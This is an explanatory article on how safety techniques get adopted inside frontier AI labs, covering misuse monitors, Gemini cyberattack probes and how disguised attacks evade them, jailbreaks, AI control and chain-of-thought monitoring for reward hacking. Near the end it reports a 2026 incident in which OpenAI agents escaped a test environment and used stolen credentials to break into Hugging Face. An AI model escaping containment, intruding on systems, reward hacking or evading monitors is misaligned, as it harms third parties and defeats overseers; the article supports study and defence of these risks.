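# How safety researchers get their work adopted inside frontier AI companies

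## How frontier AI companies decide which safety work gets done

Frontier AI companies such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, often called labs, train the most capable AI models. Their safety teams work to reduce the risks from their own company's models. These teams, along with academics and independent research groups, develop techniques such as training methods that make a model behave better and monitors, which are programs that read a model's inputs, outputs or internal signals and flag suspected harm. A technique protects people only if the company builds it into a production model (one that serves real users) or runs it alongside one. Researchers can show that a technique works, but other people usually decide whether to use it.

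A company may leave out a safety dataset that works, even if nobody there opposes safety, because training on it makes the model worse at something else. For example, a dataset might correct a bad habit in a model but weaken an ability with no visible connection to that habit. Rohin Shah, who heads Google DeepMind's safety and alignment team for artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work), told the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours that this sometimes happens with datasets for post-training, the stage at which developers refine a model's behaviour after it has learned from a huge body of text.

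In separate interviews with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Shah and Neel Nanda, who reports to him, describe in some detail how such outcomes come about. Nanda leads DeepMind's work on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. He previously worked at Anthropic, and took over the DeepMind team a few months after joining it, when its lead stepped down. Wiblin recorded Nanda's interview in July 2025, and 80,000 Hours released it on September 15 as *Neel Nanda on leading a Google DeepMind team at 26* (2025). He recorded Shah's on December 4, 2025, so it describes DeepMind in late 2025, although the podcast directory Play Podcasts dates its release to June 2, 2026. In a companion interview about interpretability, Nanda said he wants the safety team to tell decision makers when an alarming demonstration is harmless, so that they believe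 the team when a demonstration does show a danger.

Shah and Nanda are both describing their own employer, though neither claims to speak for it. Shah said his opinions were his own, and Nanda presented his account of decision making as a lesson about large organisations in general.

### Who decides

Nanda told 80,000 Hours that a company of more than roughly a thousand people can't practically be run as one mind pursuing one objective, though outsiders tend to picture it that way. The picture fits a startup fairly well, because everyone there can know everyone else and follow what is going on. In a large company, leaders delegate decisions to particular people. Others act as stakeholders, each responsible for something the organisation needs to protect, and speak up when a proposal threatens it. The decision makers are busy, so they rely on advisers or delegate parts of a decision to people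 below them. People well down the hierarchy settle many questions, while managers escalate important or disputed ones until they reach someone senior enough to resolve them.

When a listener asked whether Shah's team could veto the training or release of a dangerous model, he told 80,000 Hours that its role is advisory. If he thinks something is wrong, he goes to his manager, Anca Dragan, who started out as DeepMind's head of safety and by then co-led post-training for Gemini, Google's main family of models. If she agrees, she recommends to the next level up that the model not be launched. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, can overrule that recommendation. A safety concern has better prospects with a former head of safety who has authority over the product than with a manager who has only ever shipped products.

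Delegation also means that two parts of a company can work against each other until someone senior to both notices. When Wiblin suggested this, Nanda agreed that it can happen. A team that rejects a researcher's proposal may therefore be considering only what it has to protect, and another team might have accepted it.

### Why useful safety work can go undone

Nanda was most struck that "these companies are not efficient markets internally." In an efficient stock market, prices already reflect what traders know, so an amateur should not expect to find a bargain. Nanda mostly stays out of stocks for this reason, and he once reasoned about companies in the same way. He thought that if a safety measure would make the company money, somebody was probably doing it already, and if it would not, probably nobody would allow it. If he had been right, a safety team would change very little, which would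 be a serious objection to having one, or at least to joining one.

He now thinks this reasoning is badly wrong. Even in real markets, hedge funds sometimes make a lot of money because their experts notice what others have missed, and a safety team can likewise notice safety opportunities that product staff overlook. More importantly, financial markets contain many people whose entire job is to find mispriced assets and trade on them until the gap closes, while a company generally employs nobody to search the whole organisation for missed opportunities, especially in safety. For example, at DeepMind, where Nanda works, the AGI safety team set up a small engineering group solely to speed up its colleagues' research. Nanda reports that there was a lot to improve, even at a mature technology company, because a small team with unusual needs gets little from tools that suit everyone else.

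Habit also affects which safety work gets done. He says people in machine learning commonly believe in fixing the problems that exist today, since future ones are so hard to predict. He considers this sensible in many settings and does not regard his colleagues as negligent. But it works less well for safety, where a problem may be subtle and may become urgent before a solution is ready.

Two of Shah's examples fit this description. DeepMind used to survey its researchers about AI risk and ask what had changed their minds. With one exception, Shah recalled to 80,000 Hours, they cited an improvement in what models could do, such as the arrival of OpenAI's GPT-4. Arguments about the future seem to have changed almost nobody's mind. The second example is jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into helping with requests it should refuse. Outside researchers kept finding them and concluded that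 the companies were bad at aligning their models. According to Shah, DeepMind staff "hadn't even tried to stop the jailbreaks", because they judged the models of the time too weak for misuse to cause much harm. They began trying once the models grew stronger. Those priorities may well have been reasonable, but they also show that a defence can be absent for years without anyone having rejected it.

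Wiblin pressed a narrower version of the objection, that a company will surely get round to any safety work that improves its product, with or without a safety team. Nanda replied that a safety team can work in more depth and start earlier. Others will try to fix a problem once it causes trouble, but they will be in a hurry and reluctant to use unproven methods. The standard fix is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples of the behaviour the company wants, and it often works. Nanda doubts that it would work for deception, where the obvious worry is that training a model against the lies its developers catch will teach it to tell lies they miss. He wants other tools ready before then, such as tests that use interpretability, or monitoring of the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. His team has considerable freedom to begin such work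 six or twelve months before anyone else sees the need, although getting the result into a production model is much harder than deciding to study it.

This reply is plausible for opportunities where, as Nanda puts it, "no one minds the thing happening", because a busy company could easily leave many of them untaken. But somebody will mind a measure that would delay a launch or add heavily to running costs, and internal inefficiency gives no reason to expect such measures to get through. Nanda also doesn't compare what DeepMind adopted with what it would have adopted without him and his colleagues. His case rests on experience from inside the company, which is real evidence but comes from people with a stake in the answer.

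### Safety work that also improves the product

Safety measures are easier to get adopted when somebody wants them, not just when nobody objects. Nanda, who takes this idea further than many of his peers, argued on 80,000 Hours that safety work is probably bad if it does not advance a model's capabilities at least a little. His reasoning is that safety research aims to produce models that do what people want, which is also what customers pay for. He points to problems that already make models less useful commercially: hallucinations, in which a model confidently states falsehoods; jailbreaks; and reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is graded to earn a high score without doing the task. He makes an exception for evaluations, which measure dangers and help in a different way. He questions how other work was meant to help if it has no route to being useful.

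Nanda was answering a complaint he often hears in the safety community, that some supposed safety project is really capabilities work. The critics generally fear that more capable models bring the danger closer, so any improvement to a model has a downside. Nanda would ask whether a project differentially advances safety, rather than whether it advances capabilities at all. A project passes if it is centrally about getting the model to do what people intend, and fails if it improves the model with no real safety benefit. He would like every lab to do projects such as monitoring the chain of thought for reward hacking. This monitoring has commercial value now, and a company that has built the tools to detect cheating can later use them to look for sabotage.

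The test is hard to apply because there is no common unit for comparing a gain in safety with a gain in capability, and because an engineer who wants to build a better product can usually describe the work as safety work. Nanda concedes that the matter is "pretty nuanced". He thinks projects that greatly advance both safety and capability might be excellent. Someone who believes that the pace of AI progress is itself the main danger will disagree, and applying the test more carefully will not resolve this.

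This advice is also in some tension with the argument about inefficient markets. The more a safety measure improves the product, the more likely it is that product staff would have built something similar anyway. A safety team seems to add the most when it does work that is useful enough for colleagues to welcome, but too remote or unfamiliar for them to have started themselves.

### One model, a hundred constraints

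In Nanda's account, good ideas go unused mainly because nobody is looking for them. Shah describes a different obstacle, which affects ideas that everyone has already noticed. He told 80,000 Hours that building Gemini means producing a single set of model weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves) and running it on a single serving stack (the system that handles users' requests). The same model must follow instructions, behave safely, speak many languages and have an architecture that allows fast answers. Shah guesses that there are "probably 100 such things". A change that improves one of them can damage others in ways its author never anticipated, as happened with the dataset at the start of this section.

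Every change to the weights therefore needs a lot of checking, and the company has little time for it. Shah said that launch schedules matter a lot and that staff try to keep them as short as possible. The safety team can ask for more time to run its tests, within limits. Money is also a constraint. In his other interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda gave the example of a monitor that would double what Google spends on running Gemini. So at any given time, DeepMind can do only a few of the many things that could make its models safer.

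Wiblin asked whether this makes the company slow to respond to new dangers, and Shah said that to some extent it does. For quick responses, DeepMind relies mostly on filters outside the model, which engineers can target at particular prompts or problems and update without changing the weights. Filters can't handle some problems, and DeepMind addresses those only when their turn comes.

The same shortage has changed whom Shah wants to hire. His team has plenty of ideas, and over the year or two before the interview it came to need software engineers who will get the obvious measure working in the product more than people who would rather find the ideal measure and write a paper about it. Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR.AI, made a similar complaint about the whole field at the *London Alignment Workshop 2026*, saying that it has workable safety tools but largely fails to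 use them.

All this lies behind the advice Shah gives to outsiders. Many people who worry about AI think of the companies as adversaries, and the question about a veto assumed as much. Shah tells them to think of a company as apathetic. The two pictures recommend different behaviour. Against an adversary one needs leverage, since it will resist even a cheap improvement. An apathetic company will accept a cheap improvement if somebody else has done the work, so the thing to bring is an exact description of what to change, together with evidence that the change will not harm the other things the company cares about. (What that evidence has to cover is the subject of the next section.)

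Shah thinks companies "are well motivated but can only do a few things", and he does not believe that DeepMind is literally apathetic. He notes that safety was among Demis Hassabis's reasons for founding DeepMind, and that well before Shah arrived, the company was paying for an AGI safety team it had no need to fund. DeepMind also tests each model before launch for present-day harms, such as whether it will help to write a suicide note, and Shah says that sufficiently bad results stop the launch.

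From outside, a well-motivated but constrained company is hard to tell apart from an apathetic one, because both turn down most safety proposals. They should differ in which proposals they adopt. A well-motivated company would choose the few changes that reduce risk the most, whereas an apathetic one would choose whatever was least trouble. Checking this would require a record of what a company turned down and why. The company also partly controls how many changes it can adopt. Shah attributes the constraints to the complexity of what is being built, and much of that is surely right, but people at Google choose how long the launch schedule is and how many engineers are available to check for side effects. With a slower schedule or more people on the checks, more safety changes would presumably be adopted.

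## What gets a safety technique into a production model

Nanda told 80,000 Hours that the people who decide what goes into a frontier model want a safety technique to solve a problem they care about, leave the model's normal behaviour unchanged, cost little to run and take little work to build in. He learned this from an applied interpretability team, run by Arthur Conmy, that tries to turn research on models' internals into tools for Google's products. According to Shah, most research tests only whether a method solves its intended problem.

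### Effectiveness and side effects

A technique that works well can still go unused if nobody in the company is trying to solve the problem it addresses. DeepMind probably wouldn't have adopted even an excellent defence against jailbreaks if a researcher had offered it before the company began trying to stop them. Shah told 80,000 Hours that if people offer such research now, "we will definitely use it."

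Nanda thinks academics more often overlook side effects. His example is a monitor that cuts off users who seem to be attempting a cybercrime. The monitor must almost never fire on normal traffic, but papers often don't include a test of this.

Suppose, for illustration, that users send a model 100 million prompts a day, 1,000 of them harmful, and that a monitor catches 900 of the harmful ones. The monitor's usefulness then depends almost entirely on its false positive rate, the share of harmless prompts it flags by mistake.

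| False positive rate | Harmless prompts flagged per day | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 1,000,000 | about 0.09% |
| 0.01% | about 10,000 | about 8% |
| 0.001% | about 1,000 | about 47% |

Better detection would barely help. If the monitor with the 1% false positive rate caught all 1,000 attacks, the share of correct flags would rise only to about 0.1%. At a 90% detection rate, the company would have to refuse a million reasonable requests a day or ask reviewers to read about 1,100 harmless prompts for every attack they found. No company could act on that monitor's flags alone, though its detection and false positive rates might look respectable in a paper.

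### Running cost and implementation cost

Some safety measures cost almost nothing to run, such as adding examples to the fine-tuning data, while others are very expensive, such as having a large language model look at every query. Shah also points to latency, the time a user spends waiting. He considers a method "probably a nonstarter" if it needs many extra steps after the model finishes a response and before the user sees it.

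Nanda thinks people often forget how hard it is to implement a technique in a production model. He imagines a "Golden Rule Gemini", a variation on Golden Gate Claude. Anthropic had made Claude identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge by using a sparse autoencoder, a tool for finding the concepts a model uses internally. Nanda would find the concept "be ethical" inside Gemini and turn it on. The extra arithmetic would be a minuscule fraction of what the model already does, but an engineer would have to insert it partway through a complicated stack of matrix multiplications that colleagues have heavily optimised to do one thing. This is much easier in a research project on an open-source model, where it doesn't matter if the model runs slowly.

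The engineer would also be changing code that many other teams use to serve the model. Each team would have to check whether the change affects its own product, which could take time even if nothing broke. Nanda says there is "actually quite a lot of resistance" to changes of this kind. A new model architecture would be harder still, because it would involve the people who run pretraining, those who serve the model, and basically everyone else. A classifier that reads only the text a model produces meets much less resistance, because it does not involve the model's internals.

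A technique that needs little computing time can still be hard to add to a production model. Golden Rule Gemini would add almost no computing time, but every team that shares the serving code would have to cooperate. A second large model that reads every response needs far more computing time but is fairly easy to add. Researchers who consider only computing time will misjudge which of the two a company is more likely to adopt.

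### Getting colleagues to want it

A technique can do well on all four tests and still go unused if nobody argues for it. Nanda was struck by how much it helps to find common ground between what colleagues care about today and what he expects to be useful for AGI safety later. Colleagues who want a technique for their own reasons, which may have little to do with safety, will form a coalition and push for it.

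The first use also makes later ones easier. Once a technique is running, the team can collect data on how it behaves and work on reducing its cost. The company also has a precedent for using it and the infrastructure to run it. If the safety team later wants a variant aimed at a more worrying problem, it can ask colleagues to extend something they already do, which is much easier than asking them to add a new component. But somebody still has to build that variant, and a team that spends its time on what its allies want today may produce a good product feature and little else.

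It also helps to bring finished code. Nanda contrasts asking colleagues to accept a pull request (code changes ready to review and merge) with asking them to spend scarce engineering time on an idea he promises is good. He says most of the people who improve safety at DeepMind do so by showing that a technique works, making it cheaper or writing the code, while a few senior staff argue for the change.

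### Advice for researchers outside the company

Outside researchers can't submit code changes to Gemini, so Nanda advises them to aim their work at the company's safety team. That team knows what the product staff will ask, can run evaluations that aren't always public, and can test an idea on the real models. The outsiders' work needs to be convincing enough that the safety team thinks gathering the rest of the evidence is worth the time.

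Shah first advises asking someone at the company whether a project would be useful before putting much time into it, which surprisingly few people do. Shah gets too many emails to answer most of them himself. Nanda suggests writing to someone who joined within the past year, since they have more time and can pass a promising idea to senior colleagues. Nanda praises two outside groups, Redwood Research and METR, for talking to company staff throughout a project and not just when they have results.

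Shah says a project should also end in something the company can use, such as a solution, metric or evaluation. He thinks theoretical work that improves understanding is worth doing, but doesn't expect DeepMind to use it soon unless it concerns a core problem. Researchers who propose a solution should measure how much compute it uses and how much latency it adds, and consider how many teams it would involve. A method that reads a model's internals and also changes the software around the model would involve many teams. Datasets, metrics, evaluations and monitors are usually easier. Shah would find a dataset "fairly compelling" if it clearly improved one metric and did no apparent harm to the three others it was most likely to damage.

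Finally, he wants researchers to try hard to make the simplest method work before moving on to more complex ones. Academia rewards novelty, so researchers tend to focus on the new method and put too little effort into the baseline, the standard method they compare it with. The new method then looks better than it is.

DeepMind's own interpretability researchers had a similar experience. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) recounts that they spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. The tool was good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but much simpler methods beat it when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

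The outside research Shah considers most useful, Redwood's work on AI control, complicates the advice a little. AI control is the study of how to use a model safely even if it might be working against its developers. DeepMind already planned to monitor its models, and Redwood's contribution was largely conceptual, including a distinction between trusted and untrusted models. But Redwood also showed how to score protocols on both safety and usefulness, so a company could choose between them. That suits a team that, Shah says, has plenty of ideas and struggles mainly to implement them.

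### How probes got into Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes one adoption in detail. Conmy proposed the project, and Shah and Nanda advised on it. The aim was to detect prompts that ask Gemini for help with cyberattacks. These prompts are hard to detect because they can closely resemble requests from people defending a network, and somewhat resemble ordinary programming requests.

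Having a second language model read every prompt is expensive, so the researchers used probes instead. Probes are small classifiers that take as input a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing a prompt. Gemini computes these anyway, so only the probe adds computation. In the simplest version, the probe scores each token (a word or piece of a word) and averages the scores. For a prompt of n tokens, the result is (1/n) Σ w·xⱼ, where xⱼ is the list of activations at token j and w is a list of weights learned from labelled examples. If the result exceeds a threshold, the probe flags the prompt.

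In the tests, the averaging probe missed 99% of attacks in long prompts, because a short malicious request barely changes the average across hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. A probe that used the highest-scoring tokens instead flagged 82% of long harmless prompts, presumably because something in a million tokens will always look suspicious. For further experiments, the researchers selected a compromise that slides a window of ten tokens along the prompt, takes a weighted average within each window and keeps the highest result. They trained it only on short prompts, because training on long ones was 22 times as expensive.

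Side effects also determined the threshold they set. They weighted the false positive rate on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks because real attacks are so rare. They gave false positives on harmless security questions much less weight because they considered an occasional one acceptable.

| Monitor | Ordinary coding prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Overall weighted error |
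|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probe | 1.05% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 0.3% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

The selected probe performs almost as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's cheaper language models, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The best results came from using both, with the probe classifying the clear cases and Flash handling the uncertain ones. When about 8% of prompts went to Flash, the combination made fewer weighted errors than either did alone. Some combinations beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars are wide, so the exact ranking is uncertain, but the saving is far too large to be due to chance.

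With the hypothetical traffic from earlier, a probe with a 0.7% false positive rate would still flag about 700,000 harmless prompts a day. Everyday chat might trigger the probe less often than the coding prompts in this test, and Google could set a stricter threshold. It could also have a larger model check the flagged prompts, which would be less than 1% of the traffic. The number of remaining false alarms would depend on how often the probe and the larger model made the same mistakes.

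Google has since added probes that detect attempts to use Gemini for cyberattacks to the public versions of the model, and Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed this. They thank a separate Google group, the Gemini Introspection workstream, for putting the probes into production, and name fifteen people who worked on it, compared with seven authors on the paper. A probe is harder to install than a text classifier because it has to read the model's internals, and the number of people named gives some idea of how much work this takes. Researchers at Anthropic had already reported that probes were a promising way to detect misuse and needed little compute.

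It is less clear how well the probes protect anyone. Nanda said in his companion interview with 80,000 Hours that a crucial question was how they would hold up once people tried to break them in production. The early evidence is not encouraging, because the selected probe missed 42.5% of attacks that another Gemini model had disguised inside a story, and the researchers acknowledge that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the defence. The published numbers also come from test sets, so they don't show how many real attacks the probes have stopped. The case is modest evidence about safety, but it is strong evidence about adoption, because a safety team took a technique from research into a product with an enormous number of users.

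### Managed crises

DeepMind also already had its own reason to work on cyberattacks. Its safety framework, a written policy that links dangerous capability levels to required protections, includes early warnings that go off before a model reaches one of those levels. Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered the warning for offensive cyber capabilities. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that this created a lot of energy and interest in building protections, because DeepMind had said it would have them in place by the time a model reached the dangerous level. The timing is consistent with the warning having led to the work on probes, but doesn't prove that it did.

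A safety framework lets a company agree in advance which test results will count as alarming and what it will do about them. Nanda calls the episodes that such results trigger "managed crises". People often say that policy changes only in a crisis, and he would much rather not wait for a real one, when staff would have to rush out a fix. With a framework in place, the safety team can have a technique ready when its colleagues suddenly want one.

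This seems to require that colleagues expect the company to respect its thresholds, yet Shah opposes binding commitments, partly because researchers change their minds. Two or three years before his interview with 80,000 Hours, many people wanted to add writing about AI alignment to the pretraining data so that models could help with alignment research. Now opinion leans towards filtering it out, because it might teach a model to play a malicious AI or show it how to evade its developers' safeguards. A company that had promised to include such writing would have committed itself to a mistake.

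Shah also thinks commitments don't work, because a company that wants to escape a promise in a blog post will find a way out. He cites Anthropic, which used strong language about commitments in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy and later weakened it, rightly in his view. After the recording, Wiblin added a note that Anthropic had mostly dropped the word "commitment" from the third version. Critics called Google's first framework weak because it never used the word "commit", but Shah thinks it described more accurately what Google would do. He would rather have well-informed outside auditors judge how companies actually behave.

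Wiblin objected that commitments protect a company against future temptation, help rivals coordinate and give outsiders something specific to demand. A managed crisis may also never happen if a company can redefine the threshold as its models approach it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz raised a similar concern about Gemini 3, that the standard for an acceptable model seemed to rise along with the models' abilities. Shah replied that DeepMind had improved its tests and its understanding of the threats, but he conceded that outsiders would struggle to distinguish this from moving the goalposts. I think Shah's case against permanent promises is persuasive, but it makes the record of what companies change, and when, more important.

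DeepMind has revised its Frontier Safety Framework twice since September 2025. That month, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) introduced version 3.0, which added a threshold for models that could manipulate people's beliefs on a large scale. DeepMind already reviewed a safety case, a detailed argument that it had reduced the risks to a manageable level, before the external launch of any model that had reached a relevant threshold. Version 3.0 extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Version 3.1, from April 2026, added "tracked capability levels" in some areas to detect less extreme risks sooner. These changes create more and earlier occasions for a managed crisis.

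*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, rates the April revision of the framework as an improvement but calls its new governance section thin. The analysis also notes that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with limited external accountability.

Anthropic now publishes goals with target dates and keeps a public archive of those it has completed or meaningfully changed. In February 2026, for example, it set a goal of building an internal system that could find as many jailbreaks as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to look for them. The target date was January 1, 2027, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal on October 6, 2026. Such goals are less binding than promises, but outsiders can see whether the company met them or changed them.

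Companies sometimes hold a model back. On September 30, 2026, Google said it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). When safety concerns delay a launch, product staff have their own strong reason to want working safeguards, and a safety team with a tested technique and finished code is well placed to supply them.

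## How safety staff gain and lose influence over decisions

Leaders make many decisions that affect safety besides which techniques to adopt, such as whether a worrying test result should delay a launch, which dangers belong in the safety framework, and how much to show outside evaluators. Finished code doesn't settle these questions, and leaders rarely have time to check the evidence themselves, so their decisions depend heavily on whose interpretation they believe.

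### The trusted adviser

When Wiblin asked how someone inside a company could improve decisions that companies are making faster than they would like, Nanda told 80,000 Hours that a person whom the key decision makers trust can have a lot of impact, and that this needn't mean playing politics. He recommends becoming a neutral technical adviser who knows the subject thoroughly and isn't ideological about it.

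An adviser first has to find out who the key decision makers are, which takes some work at DeepMind because the company delegates so much. The adviser then has to build a reputation for being smart, competent and thoughtful, so that those people ask for advice when something difficult comes up. The role also requires understanding how a bureaucracy works, and Nanda admits that it involves "a lot of time spent not doing research." He gives the example of Shah, whom he considers very influential in moving DeepMind in safer directions, largely through this approach.

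Nanda thinks the safety community sometimes feels it must make everything sound dangerous or nobody will listen. He wants DeepMind's safety team to call out scaremongering instead. Suppose a team sees 20 alarming results in a year, and two of them matter. If it raises the alarm over all 20, only one alarm in ten will matter, and leaders will probably stop paying attention, as people do with a monitor that gives too many false positives. If it raises only four, including the two that matter, half of its alarms will be right.

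Judging advisers by results works less well for unlikely disasters. If an adviser correctly warns that a model has a 5% chance of causing serious harm, no harm will follow 19 times out of 20, and leaders who judge by results will conclude that the adviser exaggerated. An adviser who needs to be believed next time then has a reason to keep quiet about such risks, although they are among the ones a safety team most needs to raise. Leaders could avoid this by judging the reasoning behind a warning instead of the outcome, but that takes the time and expertise they were relying on the adviser to supply.

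Persuading people that a risk is real may not change what they do. Beth Barnes, who founded and runs the evaluation nonprofit METR, used to work at OpenAI. In an interview that 80,000 Hours released in June 2025, she recalled that many colleagues there, if asked the right series of questions, would give a 10% or 20% chance that their work would lead to killing all humans, "but it just wasn't really connecting."

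A good adviser has to say what the company should do about a risk. Wiblin suggested that accurate information about threats and safeguards earns more goodwill than always demanding the safer option. Nanda broadly agreed, but added that "just do the safer thing" is far too simple as advice because there are many ways to make a frontier model safer. DeepMind can make only a few safety changes at a time, so an adviser who can say which ones matter most is more useful to its leaders than one who supports them all.

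Nanda is praising his own boss, and he didn't name a decision that Shah had changed. Shah may well be as influential as Nanda believes, but outsiders would struggle to find such a decision, since advisers mostly succeed in private and the decision maker gets the credit.

### Who does the persuading

Barnes doubts that most technical people who join a company to influence it will succeed. She often meets people who plan to nudge a company in a good direction from inside, and her response is, "But you're a really introverted, technical person." She says they spend about eight hours a day coding, so influencing the company makes no sense as their specialisation. She sees a place for someone who is very good at institutional politicking and plans to spend most of their time on it. She also wants each company to have at least a few people who care about safety, to implement basic protections,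 run basic evaluations and watch for egregious misconduct.

Wiblin put a version of this objection to Nanda, who said there was definitely some truth to it. He too meets people who care about safety and assume that working at a frontier AI company will make things go well. He thinks this is probably better than nothing, but that they could do much better with a plan, such as becoming very good at navigating the organisation or a widely respected technical expert.

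His main reply is that most safety staff at DeepMind don't need either skill, because a few senior people, such as Shah and Dragan, deal with the rest of the company. In some respects, supplying them with evidence and code takes more time than the persuading does. A researcher who codes for eight hours a day may be doing what Shah needs before he can recommend something.

This is a good answer for someone who joins a team with capable leaders, but it also means that the whole team's influence depends on very few people. If Shah left or senior colleagues stopped trusting him, his team's results would be just as sound but less likely to reach anyone who could act on them. A new researcher should therefore look at least as closely at who leads the safety team, and whether the company listens to them, as at the research itself.

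The senior roles also require abilities that research doesn't teach. Nanda said people could do well at a company with little interest in safety if they had experience navigating organisations, a knack for noticing and creating opportunities, and the ability to work comfortably with people they disagree with on important matters. He thinks people who can set such disagreements aside, rather than grit their teeth every day, are better diplomats and less likely to burn out.

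Barnes and Nanda agree on more than their exchange through Wiblin suggests. Neither expects a typical engineer to steer a company in spare moments, and both value people who implement safety measures. They disagree mainly about research that would benefit the whole field. Barnes would prefer most of it to be done outside the companies.

### What ethics staff have reported

Staff who promote ethics inside technology companies have faced a similar task for longer. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed people whose job was to bring AI ethics into product development. They call these workers "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had to establish new practices in organisations that had announced ethical principles but changed little about how they made products.

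The interviewees described three main obstacles. They struggled to get ethics prioritised when everyone was working towards the next product launch. Their companies rewarded progress on metrics, and ethical improvements are hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations also cut them off from the colleagues and knowledge they depended on. Without reliable procedures to support them, people who raised ethical problems took on much of the risk personally, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds.

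Launch pressure almost certainly affects AI safety staff too, since Shah describes it at DeepMind. Reorganisations should hurt trusted advisers even more than they hurt other staff, because an adviser whose main ally moves to another division has to build trust again with someone new. Metrics are probably less of a problem for safety researchers, who can often measure what they do, as the work on Gemini's probes shows, although nobody has a good metric for a catastrophe that didn't happen.

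Some frontier AI companies have leaders who publicly say that AI could be catastrophic, which gives safety staff an opening that many ethics staff lacked. The study is a reason to take the obstacles seriously, but while interviews of this kind can show how people lose influence, they can't show how often it happens.

### Speaking in public

People who want to be trusted inside a company usually have to be careful about how they act outside it. Companies may start selecting for this caution before they hire someone. Barnes thinks AI companies select moderately against people with very strong principles. She considers this reasonable in many ways, because people inclined to act alone will, on average, do unhelpful things.

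In 2025, members of the AI safety community argued about whether this carefulness does too much harm. Critics outside the companies wanted safety researchers who think the race to build superhuman AI is reckless to say so publicly, and to say they would rather everyone, including their own employer, stopped. A friendly aside at the start of a technical interview would have been enough for them.

The critics worried that researchers' silence could make the danger seem smaller than it is. Policymakers notice when the people closest to a danger don't ask anyone to stop it, and may conclude that it can't be so bad. Listeners who hear a researcher talk cheerfully about technical progress may think that the scientists have things under control. Companies also cite their safety research to justify building risky systems, so a researcher who says nothing lends them credibility. The critics thought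 that if a company would punish an employee for an honest aside, the employee should probably leave and explain why.

Safety staff said that large companies let employees speak to journalists and podcasters only while they trust them not to cause trouble. Someone who embarrasses the company will probably lose that permission long before losing their job. The greater harm would be to their colleagues, because senior figures might start to see safety researchers in general as troublemakers and stop listening to them. The staff thought a well-argued internal memo, or a frank comment in a company-wide channel, would do more to change minds at less risk.

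The critics and sceptics also disagreed about whether a small group of employees could make a difference. The critics thought even a dozen respected people at one company could change what their colleagues felt able to say. The sceptics doubted that a handful of researchers would matter when famous scientists were already giving the same warning and the companies' chief executives weren't asking for a halt. They also doubted that even 50 employees, out of thousands, would call for a halt.

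In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta jointly asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI development deliberately, but they didn't ask anyone to stop. Stan (2026) reported on their statement in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The published version, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), lists 1,171 signatories. Some went further in personal comments, and Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion".

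The signatories included Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI chief research officer Mark Chen, and Dragan. Signing a statement alongside one's bosses takes much less courage than contradicting them, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of how many employees would call for a halt on their own.

It does show that the limits on what staff can safely say may change quickly. The statement followed an incident that month in which OpenAI's own agents broke into another company's servers, and I suspect the incident had more influence than any argument about candour. DeepMind's surveys of its own researchers had suggested the same.

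Nanda and Shah may have meant everything they said, but people are careful in public, so they probably chose to leave some things out. A listener can't tell what those things were.

### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three well-established safety researchers at OpenAI, completely lost the company's trust in the autumn of 2026. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they write that Korbak had co-written the company's safety strategy, and that Wang had co-led its programme of safety cases and coined the term "pacing" that the July statement used. Balesni, a founding member of the evaluation group Apollo Research, worked on alignment evaluations. He and Korbak also studied monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing by reading its chain of thought.

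The dispute grew partly out of the July incident. OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its agents had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, where developers share AI models (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records. Korbak was METR's technical point of contact, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. METR published a detailed report in late August.

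On October 1, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed all three researchers. OpenAI said at the time that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). A week later, the researchers published a letter they had sent to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, and each gave a separate account on social media.

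Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out. He said the only reason he was given was how he had communicated with METR, and that nobody told him what he had said wrong or when, or put anything in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to the letter, the investigation was unprecedented, OpenAI was developing its policies as it went along, and Korbak made every effort to follow the policies in place at the time.

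Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. He said that in his exit call, OpenAI complained that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. According to the letter, he coordinated this work with board members and top executives, checked with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

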